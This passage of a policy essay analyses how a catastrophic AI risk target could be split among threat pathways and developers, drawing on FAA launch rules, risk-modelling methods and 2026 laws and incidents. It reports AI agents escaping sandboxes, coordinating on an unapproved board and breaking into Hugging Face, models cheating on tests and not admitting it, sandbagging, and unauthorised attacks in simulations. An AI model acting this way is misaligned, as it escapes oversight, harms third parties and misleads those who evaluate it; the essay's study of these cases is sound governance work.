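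These differences are tolerable while the lists only guide a company's testing. Under a risk target, a regulator would need one list for all developers, because otherwise each developer could leave out the pathway on which its products were most dangerous.

### Why a narrower limit has to be stricter

Under the rule that Koessler and colleagues propose, a limit on one threat pathway has to be stricter than a limit on all AI risk because it covers fewer scenarios. If society accepts a one in 10,000 yearly risk from AI and there are four equally dangerous pathways, each should have a limit of one in 40,000. A regulator who applied the one in 10,000 limit to each pathway would be accepting a total risk of four in 10,000.

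The mistake is easy to make when different bodies regulate different hazards. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of industries and countries in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Differences in benefits or costs may explain some of that variation, but a factor of 100,000 is hard to justify. With a fixed total, somebody would at least have to compare the limits.

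Their example of the rule comes from rocket launches. The US once had separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and the blast wave from an explosion. It replaced them with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three. Since

$$3 \times \frac{30}{1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{90}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{10{,}000},$$

the overall limit stayed about the same.

The arithmetic is right, but the history is more complicated, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, explained when it proposed the change in the Federal Register (2014). In 1999 the agency limited only the risk from debris, using the US Air Force's figure of 30 in a million. It later proposed the same figure for all three hazards combined. Commenters objected that this was too low, and the agency lacked the launch data to justify a higher combined limit. In 2006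 it instead gave each hazard its own limit of 30 in a million. The number in the rule stayed the same, but the permitted total was now three times the combined limit the agency had proposed, which is the error the scope rule is meant to prevent.

The separate limits also produced strange decisions. A rocket that scored exactly 30 in a million on each hazard could launch with a total of 90. One that scored 31 for debris and zero for the others could not, although its total risk was about a third as high. The agency concluded that it should judge a launch by how many people it might seriously injure, regardless of which hazard caused the injuries.

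A single limit on total risk lets the operator decide how to divide it among hazards. The Air Force put the debris risk of a 2012 SpaceX launch at between 98 and 121 in a million, three to four times the old limit for debris, so SpaceX needed a waiver. The toxic risk was under 10 in a million and the blast risk was practically zero, so the total was at most about 131 in a million. The new limit would allow that, because the agency rounds the total to one significant digit. SpaceX could have used its spare allowance for toxic gas to cover debris instead of having to reduce the debris risk.

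Rounding can affect how much risk a limit allows. Under the FAA's final rule, *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016), any estimate up to 149 in a million counts as 1 in 10,000. ACTA, a company that analyses launch risks, objected that this was effectively 50% looser than Air Force and NASA practice. The FAA replied that the estimates were too uncertain for the difference to mean anything. For one Falcon 9 mission, two equally valid methods had given probabilities of failure over Eurasia that differed by about 40%. The extra digit may be meaningless for any one launch, but a rule that always rounds estimates as high as 149 in a million down to 100 will allow more risk over many launches.

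The launch figures differ from an AI risk target because they are ceilings for each launch, not shares of a total, and because they are expected casualties instead of probabilities. A one in 10,000 chance of seriously injuring one person and a one in ten million chance of injuring 1,000 people have the same expected number of casualties, but only the larger accident is close to a catastrophe.

The agency could combine its hazards partly because it had a common scale for injuries. It had earlier worried that the estimates for each hazard used incompatible assumptions. A cautious analyst studying blast waves assumes everyone is indoors, near glass that might shatter. For toxic gas, the same analyst assumes some people are outdoors. Adding the two estimates would count some people as both indoors and outdoors. By 2014 the agency thought realistic assumptions, and counting only injuries above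 a fixed level of severity, would mostly solve this. It also had the record of more than 5,000 Air Force launches. AI has no such record, and estimates for cyberattacks are often in dollars, while those for biological weapons are in deaths.

### From one scenario to a yearly probability

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed proposal for producing such estimates. They first choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their categories give 560 combinations for cyberattacks alone. They discard the implausible ones, such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded military system, and keep a smaller set that represents the rest, including some attacks that AI might newly make possible.

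For each scenario they estimate how many groups would try, how often each would try, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success would do. They split the chance of success into steps. If there are $N$ groups, each makes $a$ attempts a year, and every attempt has to pass $k$ steps with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_k$, the expected number of successful attacks a year is

$$N \times a \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k.$$

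They first fill in these numbers for attackers who use little or no AI, relying on past incidents and expert review. They checked that the experts were paying attention by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities sent to one reviewer. He objected to all three, which is reassuring, though the test was small.

They then estimate what AI adds. Experts look at a task from a standard test and judge, for example, how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain kind of malware if it has an AI model that can reliably do that task but nothing harder. The experts answer separately, discuss their answers and revise them. They repeat this for about five levels of ability, so that anyone can later use a new model's test scores to look up its risk. A computer then draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges and calculates the risk for each, giving a spread of possible results instead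 of a single number.

One of Murray and colleagues' models covers ransomware attacks in which a criminal group both locks a victim's files and threatens to publish them. It predicts that each group would carry out substantially more attacks once AI models could do nearly all the tasks in BountyBench, a security test. They expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice, which makes the prediction easier to test than one that risk will rise "significantly".

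The power grid attack shows how the steps combine. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try | 10 | 10 |
| Attempts per group per year | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chance of entering the power company's network | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of reaching the control systems from there | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of staying undetected for long enough | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that the blackout becomes a catastrophe | 1% | 1% |
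| **Catastrophes per year** | **0.5 in 100,000** | **4 in 100,000** |

AI doubles three of the numbers. No single doubling looks alarming, but together they make a catastrophe eight times as likely. The added risk of 3.5 in 100,000 per year is the figure to compare with a share of an AI risk target, because the other 0.5 would be there without AI. Because the baseline is fixed, the increase would be visible even if it built up over a long series of releases.

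The table also shows where a safeguard would help. If the power company halved the chance of an intruder reaching its control systems, it would halve the risk from every AI model, including models that nobody can withdraw. A regulator who counted only by developer might not think to ask the power company for this safeguard.

But a scenario is only a small part of a pathway. Murray and colleagues wanted to estimate total risk but couldn't, because credible estimates required so much detail that they had to give up breadth. To use their method with a limit for a whole category, they would work out how the chosen scenario relates to the category and convert the limit accordingly. If the grid attack makes up half of the catastrophic risk that AI adds through cyberattacks, the pathway's total is 7 in 100,000, and if it makes up a fifth, 17.5 in 100,000. The regulator would have little evidence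 for either fraction, and the choice of fraction could matter more than most of the numbers in the table.

Some of the method's other simplifications probably make its estimates too low. The equations normally include a "leak" term for routes that nobody has modelled, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero. They also warn that the method is likely to underestimate risk when a few extreme events cause most of the damage, and they would model those events separately. This is a serious limitation for a target that covers only extreme events. If testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model deliberately performs badly, the estimates for every pathway will be too low.

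The method also requires a lot of expert time. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work by experts who understand both AI and the danger in question. Murray and colleagues tried using AI models as substitute experts, and the models' estimates closely matched those of one of two human groups. They have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. For biological weapons, a laboratory trial could estimate the chance that a novice completes a step, but loss of control has no ordinary baseline to start from.

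Where probability estimates are this weak, a fixed requirement may be safer than relying on them. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain events. They think today's AI systems are too opaque for strong guarantees like these. A regulator could still require specific barriers around the most dangerous systems, in addition to giving loss of control a share of the target.

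### Events with two pathways, or none

The most practical objection to using pathways alone is that no single party is naturally responsible for a pathway. Larkfield can withdraw Alder, but it can't eliminate the cyberattack pathway, which also involves its rivals, the criminals and the power company. If the risk on that pathway doubles, the regulator knows that something has gone wrong but not whom to order to fix it.

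Pathways also overlap. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the event was both a cyberattack and a loss of control. A future system might escape, hack into a laboratory and order the materials for a virus, which would put one catastrophe on three pathways. Suppose the cyberattack and loss-of-control pathways each have a yearly risk of 3 in 100,000, and the same events account for 1 in 100,000 of each. Adding the two gives 6 in 100,000, but the true risk is 5 in 100,000 because the sum counts the shared events twice.

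A regulator could avoid this double counting by assigning each event to the pathway where it began. An attack that a person ordered would count as misuse, and one that an AI system started without permission would count as loss of control, whatever weapon it used. This rule seems better than sorting by the final weapon, because the company able to prevent an event would usually do so near its start. Some cases would still be hard to classify, such as when a criminal gives an agent a small task that it turns into a large attack.

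An event that belongs to no pathway is worse, because nobody counts it. US launch rules have a gap like this. When the FAA combined the hazards in 2016, it also set separate limits for launch and reentry, because an operator checks the spacecraft in orbit before deciding to bring it down. ACTA asked about a spacecraft that fails the check, can't be repaired, and eventually falls back to Earth by itself. The FAA agreed that neither limit covered this, because the law lets it license only deliberate reentries.

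AI is likely to have more gaps than rocketry, and less familiar ones. Murray and colleagues accept that their way of choosing scenarios favours attacks that have happened before. Experts warned them about unprecedented combinations, such as an AI agent using a self-spreading AI program to attack autonomous vehicles. They think it may be reasonable to leave these out of a 12-month forecast because they are probably a small part of the risk. That may be true of ordinary cybercrime, but it is less convincing for AI catastrophes, none of which has happened yet.

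### A reserve and a grid

An AI regulator could keep a reserve for unlisted pathways, like the one for small training runs. The launch rules suggest how to run it. The current version, *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), counts the three familiar hazards together and leaves any other hazard to the FAA's Administrator. The AI regulator could likewise require a developer that discovers a new danger to report it and wait for a decision. The regulator could then move some of the reserve to a new pathway.

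Nobody could check whether the unlisted risk was within the reserve. In practice, the reserve would only tighten the limits on the known pathways. A reserve is still worth setting, because a regulator who gave the whole target to known pathways would be assuming that the list was complete.

The lack of an owner has a different remedy, which is to divide each pathway again among developers. With a target of 10 in 100,000 per year, a reserve of 2 and five developers, the result might look like this:

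| Yearly risk per 100,000 | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Loss of control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Four rivals together | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| All five developers | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Reserve | | | | 2.0 |
| **Risk target** | | | | **10.0** |

Each share now has a company responsible for it, and the regulator can still see how much risk comes through each pathway. If the risk from cyberattacks exceeds its limit, the regulator can ask every company in that column for cuts, perhaps in proportion to their risk. The reserve would also have to cover small developers, unless they had a row of their own.

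However, the grid brings back the problem with rockets. Suppose Larkfield's risks are 0.9 for cyberattacks, 0.1 for biological weapons and 0.3 for loss of control. It fails because its cyberattack risk exceeds its share, even though its total is only 1.3. A rival that uses up all its shares passes with a total of 1.6.

Letting companies swap allowances would help. Larkfield could give a rival 0.4 of its allowance for biological weapons in return for 0.4 of the rival's allowance for cyberattacks. Every total in the table would stay the same, and Larkfield would pass. Alternatively, the regulator could follow the FAA and limit only each company's total, using the pathways just to estimate risk.

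That is probably the better system once the estimates are good enough to add together. They aren't yet, and a company could use a doubtful claim that it had reduced its loss-of-control risk to justify a more dangerous hacking tool. Separate limits prevent this, so they are worth their inefficiency for now, with swaps allowed only between pathways that the regulator can measure about equally well.

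Even then, the regulator shouldn't take the individual figures too literally. Five developers and three pathways make fifteen shares, each of about one in 200,000. The FAA wouldn't trust a second significant digit even for a rocket that had flown many times. The regulator also needs a rule for the terrorists who combine Alder with a rival's model, because their attack belongs to one pathway but two companies. As with the asbestos mines, it could hold both companies fully responsible but count the attack only once in the pathway's total.

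## Who can answer for a share, and who can act on it

A regulator can hold two companies responsible for one attack only if both have legal duties. Whatever the unit, each share of the risk target needs a company with a legal duty to reduce the risk and enough control to do it.

### Whom current laws bind

The main frontier AI laws place duties on companies, although many of those duties concern one model at a time. Article 101 of the EU AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission fine a company that fails to test or report on a model that poses systemic risk. The fine can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, even if the failure concerns only one model.

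California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, also mixes the two. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a risk summary for each new or substantially changed model they make available to others.

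Only large developers face the Act's fines, which are at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

This revenue test could miss dangerous companies. A lab with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell would not count as large, whatever it was training. A company whose sales grew from $400 million to $5 billion during 2026 would not count as large until January 2027.

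*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, describes a way to close the first gap. The bill's lowest tier has no revenue test, so any developer that passes the compute threshold would have to report incidents. The top tier, for developers with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, would cover about five companies and require continuing assessment by a licensed outside body. These are also the companies most likely to need individual shares of a risk target.

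New York and Illinois have largely copied California's law. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models and included a test based on computing cost, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording, which Illinois's SB 315 matches. Without the distillation clause, a small model such as Alder Mini could fall outside New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

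The fines also differ greatly in size. If Larkfield had a turnover of $10 billion, the EU could fine it $300 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, about a seventieth of Heim and Koessler's estimate of the hardware cost of a single 10^26 run. Amendments to the bill cut that maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A $1 million fine would give a company little reason to abandon an expensive run, unless the state could prove many violations.

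California's law also penalises a large developer for failing to publish or report what it should, for misleading statements, and for breaking its own framework, but not for posing too much risk. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had broken its safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. That claim depends on what OpenAI had promised. A company that promised less would have less to answer for, whereas a share of a risk target would set the same kind of limit on every company.

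### One break-in, five possible accounts

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models ran as agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet, but the agents got out, exchanged messages on an unapproved board, and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass their test. About 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack, according to the news site Mission Local. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

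Although the break-in was not a catastrophe and would not by itself have used up any of a risk target, it was evidence that a catastrophe was more likely than people had thought. A regulator would therefore have to raise the estimate of the risk counted against somebody's share. Suppose the increase is 0.5 in 100,000 per year.

The research model's account is the obvious place to put it, but a count by model would miss the part of the danger that lay in the model's surroundings. OpenAI shut down the model's whole family by 23 July and locked away the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Two days later it reported stopping all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. The model's account would then fall almost to zero, and the regulator might conclude that the danger had gone. Yet according to OpenAI's technical report, on 19 July agents running a different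 internal model used material that the first group had left behind to regain control of one of OpenAI's own systems.

The case for assigning the 0.5 to training runs is stronger than it seems, because the behaviour began during training. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI later found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common during a run that contributed to the research model. Training had reinforced some of the cheating, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to cheat in the July tests.

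However, GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI traces the message-writing partly to earlier training in legitimate teamwork. Nobody knows how to split 0.5 in 100,000 among all these runs. METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether particular reinforcement-learning runs caused the misbehaviour. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Dividing the target by training run would also leave out the decision to test the models with most of their usual safeguards switched off.

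OpenAI's account as a developer would include that decision, both models, all the runs and its staff's mistakes. In late May, one internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. When the agents' activity caused an outage a week later, the leaders handling the outage did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. Another company with the same models might have stopped the test in June.

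Even "the developer" can mean more than one legal entity. OpenAI's governance framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's SB 53, while OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of its models in the EU. If each had its own share, the group could increase its total allowance by setting up another subsidiary. A regulator should give one share to the whole group, much as SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue, and make the parent company answer for it.

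The public also has much better evidence about the agents than about the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days the three spent at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI limited the period they could examine. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. A regulator checking a developer's share would need to know both.

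The deployment may best explain why these models did so much damage. After the incident, OpenAI designed an evaluation to measure how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Both the evaluation and the figure are OpenAI's own, but even a tenfold difference would justify separate accounts for the test and the public product.

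A count by deployment could still have missed the break-in. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so an internal test does not qualify. A regulator could use a broader definition, but would then have to decide how many deployments there were. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, and if each sandbox counted as a deployment with its own account, there would be about 1,200 accounts, none of which would include the danger from the agents working together.

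If events are sorted by where they began, the break-in would count towards loss of control, because nobody ordered the attack. The loss-of-control account would also include the incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, in which their models entered outside organisations' systems without permission. The regulator would see a pattern in that single account, but each incident might look like an isolated mistake if the three companies had separate accounts.

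A regulator looking at the whole pathway would also notice other companies that could reduce the risk. Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials. JFrog, whose software service the agents had exploited, worked with OpenAI to check fixes. But neither company trained the models, and it would be unfair to give either a share of AI risk just because an AI company's agents had attacked its software.

### An incident that nobody had to report

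The break-in also seems to have escaped the reporting laws. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls, that it do so outside a test designed to provoke the deception, and that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think it is arguable whether the break-in met the first two conditions and that the third would be the hardest to satisfy.

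At a hearing in August, a California official said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The state's attorney general has since announced an investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that the rule is circular, because a company must know how serious an incident was before it has to report it, but the purpose of reporting is to find that out.

This matters more for a risk target than for an ordinary safety law, because a regulator can't wait for catastrophes to test its estimates and has to learn from near misses. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says OpenAI supports requiring a company to notify any organisation whose protected systems its models broke into during development or testing. Such a rule would have covered Hugging Face. The regulator would need the same notice, plus enough detail to decide whose estimate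 to change.

### What the developers stopped

The work that AI companies stopped in 2026 shows which controls they actually have. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided in August to hold its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives 28 August as the end of the hold. In the same month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described halting external cyber evaluations and pausing higher-risk training environments.

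| Decision in 2026 | What it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blocks its hacking test (July) | One use of several models | The test was still off in late August |
| OpenAI locks away the research model (July) | A model and its derivatives | OpenAI reviews each proposed use before allowing a restart |
| OpenAI holds its largest planned run (August) | A training run | OpenAI lifted the hold on 28 August |
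| Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations and pauses some training (August) | A use of its models, and parts of training | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI halts training of its most capable models (September) | Several training runs | Training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | A release | OpenAI reportedly hopes to train the same base model further |
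| Anthropic delays new models (November) | Much of one developer's work | Anthropic planned the delay to last until January |

In every case the developer made the decision, but only the last decision affected anything close to a whole developer. The others stopped a particular use, model, run or release. OpenAI, for example, did not have to close ChatGPT after one hacking test went wrong. These cases are good evidence for making the developer answer for a share while letting it choose what to stop.

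The smaller units differ in how easy they are to control. OpenAI began blocking the test within about a day of the alert on 19 July. Shutting down the research model's family took until 23 July, and staff found another version still running six days later. A regulator should therefore not assume that a company can easily withdraw a model, because the company may lose track of versions on its own computers.

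Most of these decisions also prevented new risk instead of reducing existing risk. If Larkfield exceeds its yearly share because of its coding agent, it has to restrict the agent, because pausing the next training run will not bring it back under. Shelving a release has a similar limit, since the company's own engineers can still use the model. A regulator who counted only runs or releases could see many pauses while the risk from existing systems stayed the same.

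OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs, and it acknowledges significant delays to its research. These sacrifices make its pauses more credible than a promise to be careful. But OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to restart, and it lifted the hold on its largest run ten days after announcing it. Under a binding share, the company would have to show a regulator that its risk was back within the limit before restarting.

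SB 53 does not give California that power, since its main penalty is a fine. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, would have required companies to maintain a kill switch and have annual outside audits. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local he believes SB 1047 would have covered the July incident. No one can know whether the bill would have prevented the break-in, but a duty to maintain a means of shutdown would at least ensure that the company answering for a share could act on it.

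### After the weights are public

A developer loses most of its control over a model when it publishes the weights, because anyone can then download and run the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, examine how this affects safety rules. They work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Many standard safeguards depend on the developer being able to restrict access, monitor use or withdraw the model. With open weights the developer can do none of these, and a fix reaches only the users who choose to install it.

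Although removing safeguards takes little training, running and modifying the largest models still requires expertise and expensive hardware, so at first the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But a skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for people who couldn't have done this themselves.

Suppose Larkfield publishes the weights of Birch, and people misusing them create a risk of 0.5 in 100,000 per year. If Larkfield's share is 2 in 100,000, four releases like this would use it up for as long as the models remained useful to attackers. Larkfield could not reduce the risk by withdrawing the models, and if it went bankrupt, the risk would remain and nobody would answer for it.

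The best reason to count the risk against Larkfield's share anyway is that the company chose to publish Birch and controlled every copy until then. It could have fine-tuned Birch the way an attacker would, to see how dangerous it became. It could also have removed dangerous material from the training data. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never learned, though an attacker can still supply the missing information later. If the risk stopped counting against Larkfield's share on publication, the company could escape responsibility for a dangerous model by giving it away.

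Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A developer that expected to answer for later misuse would have good reason to do the same. Tse and colleagues also recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

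The main objection is that Larkfield would have to answer for strangers it could not identify or stop. A fine might punish the decision to publish, but it would not make any downloaded copy safer. The prospect of a permanent charge could also amount to a ban on publishing the most capable models. Open models have safety benefits, because independent researchers can examine them closely and defenders can run them on their own computers.

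Hugging Face needed one of those benefits in July, when safety guardrails prevented it from using US models to investigate the break-in and it relied on GLM 5.2 instead, according to Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. If the regulator counted only possible misuse, it would treat GLM 5.2 purely as a danger, even though the model helped the victim. The regulator should therefore estimate an open model's effect on the total risk, including any attacks it helps prevent.

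California's definition of catastrophic risk also limits a developer's ability to argue that its model adds little risk because similar ones were already available. The definition excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so the exclusion doesn't cover information available only from a rival's model.

On balance, the risk should count against the original developer, at least for misuse it could have foreseen, because someone has to be responsible and there is rarely a better candidate. Under SB 53, a person who modifies a downloaded model appears to become a frontier developer only if they use more than 10^26 operations themselves. If a regulator found a company distributing a version without safeguards, it could count the extra risk against that company instead. If the original developer closed down, the risk would have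 to go into the reserve, which would shrink everyone else's shares.

### After a theft

Stolen weights raise a similar problem, except that the developer did not choose to give up control. Before any theft, Larkfield decides how many copies of Alder exist, who can access them and how well it guards them, though it could fairly say afterwards that it was the victim of a crime, perhaps by a foreign state with far greater resources. California's definition of catastrophic risk already includes risk from a developer's "storage" of a model, and the state requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights.

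A share can encourage good security before a theft. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals Alder, and a one in 1,000 chance that the thief then causes a catastrophe within the year. Larkfield's account should include

$$0.01 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}.$$

If better security halves the chance of theft, the charge halves too, and Larkfield can use the difference for another product.

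Once the theft has happened, the yearly risk is one in 1,000, which is ten times a target of one in 10,000 for all AI. Even if Larkfield and all its rivals shut down completely, the total would still be far too high. At that point the people best able to reduce the risk are outside the AI companies: police and intelligence agencies, the operators of likely attack targets, and perhaps the firms that rent out the computing power a thief would need to run a large model.

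They could act only if they knew about the theft. Under SB 53, stealing a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident when it results in death or bodily injury. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report model theft even when it has caused no harm. A regulator with a risk target would need that report immediately, because the theft in this example makes the risk from stolen copies of Alder a hundred times higher.

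## What can be measured for each unit

The one in 1,000 chance that a thief with Alder's weights causes a catastrophe is invented. A regulator would need a real estimate, but no AI catastrophe has happened, so there is no record to base one on. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, treats catastrophic risk as something companies can't observe and have to infer from evidence such as test scores. The inference can go wrong if the scores don't track the risk, or if two competent assessors reach different answers about the same model.

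A regulator could count training compute, test a model's capabilities, watch how a deployed system behaves, or estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly. Compute is the easiest to measure but the least direct indicator of risk. The target limits the probability of a catastrophe, which regulators can estimate but not measure.

### Operations and test scores

The regulator can observe how much computation a training run used, but has to assume that the computation produced dangerous abilities and that those abilities will lead to harm.

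Testing the finished model replaces the first assumption with evidence. Testers observe how many tasks the model completes with a given set of tools and a given budget. But they still have to assume that the model performed as well as it could and that a criminal with more money couldn't get better results from it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that letting AI agents use more computing power during a test changes both their measured ability and how fast the whole field seems to be advancing.

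METR (2026) ran into another problem in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gives each model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then calculates the model's *time horizon*, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the model's success rate falls to 50%.

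Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
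| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure in the table, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three results robust. Each way of scoring has some merit. Counting every cheat as a failure could hide a dangerous skill, because real hackers look for loopholes too. But a model that comes across the answer hasn't shown that it could do the task without it.

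METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. Cheating affects other tests too. AISI reports that every model it has checked for cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

A time horizon describes a model and is measured in hours of software work. Even if METR had measured Sol's time horizon perfectly, a regulator could not turn it into a yearly probability of catastrophe without knowing who would use Sol, for what, and how often they would succeed.

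Companies usually summarise their test results as a level, which is coarser still. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper option; and Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient. OpenAI treats all three as "High" in both cyber and biological risk. That is enough to decide that all three need strong safeguards, but a regulator who gave each model a share of the risk target would also need to know how much less dangerous Luna was than Sol.

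A very high test score can also mislead. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol had failed every time. The newer model's median run cost $168. In the grid attack, AI gave criminals a 20% chance of entering the power company's network. If a regulator read AISI's result as a 100% chance of entry, the estimated risk would rise from 4 to 20 in 100,000 per year.

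The test doesn't establish the chance of a successful attack on a real power company, because the simulated network had no human defenders and the models ran without their usual safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, AISI thinks that better software around the models, or a person steering them, could improve their results. The true chance could therefore be well below 100% and still well above 20%. The test is strong evidence that the risk has risen, but it can't show by how much.

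### What people do with a model

A trial with human users comes closer to measuring harm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the laboratory methods.

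Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Leading models already outperformed experts on written biology tests, so anyone judging by test scores alone would have expected AI to help the novices far more than it did. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The result is less reassuring than it looks, because so few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. People with AI also got further through almost every stage of the work. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

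That interval is fairly narrow for one task, but an estimate for a whole attack multiplies several such factors. If there were three, all at the same end of the interval, AI could multiply the attacker's chance of success by as little as 0.4 or as much as 18.

The trial covers part of a threat pathway. Its participants could switch freely between three companies' products, so a regulator could not assign the result to any one model or developer. The trial can't give a yearly probability because it left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, and it wasn't designed to find out how many people would attempt an attack in a year. Hong and colleagues warn that it may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case either, which is what a target for catastrophes is mostly about.

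The trial also shows that this kind of evidence takes a long time to produce. The last session was in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. Even during the eight weeks, two new models came out and the organisers added them. A regulator who wanted trial results for current models would usually have to rely on results for the previous year's.

### What a system does on its own

An AI agent can also cause harm that nobody asked for, so testers give it tools and a task and watch what it does. In AISI's September 2026 simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

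OpenAI found the opposite in its own simulation using internal coding tasks, where Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol. Both results could be right, because the two simulations gave the models different work under different conditions. Astra may be safer than Sol in everyday coding but more dangerous in a security test. These rates therefore describe deployments, although people tend to quote them as facts about the models.

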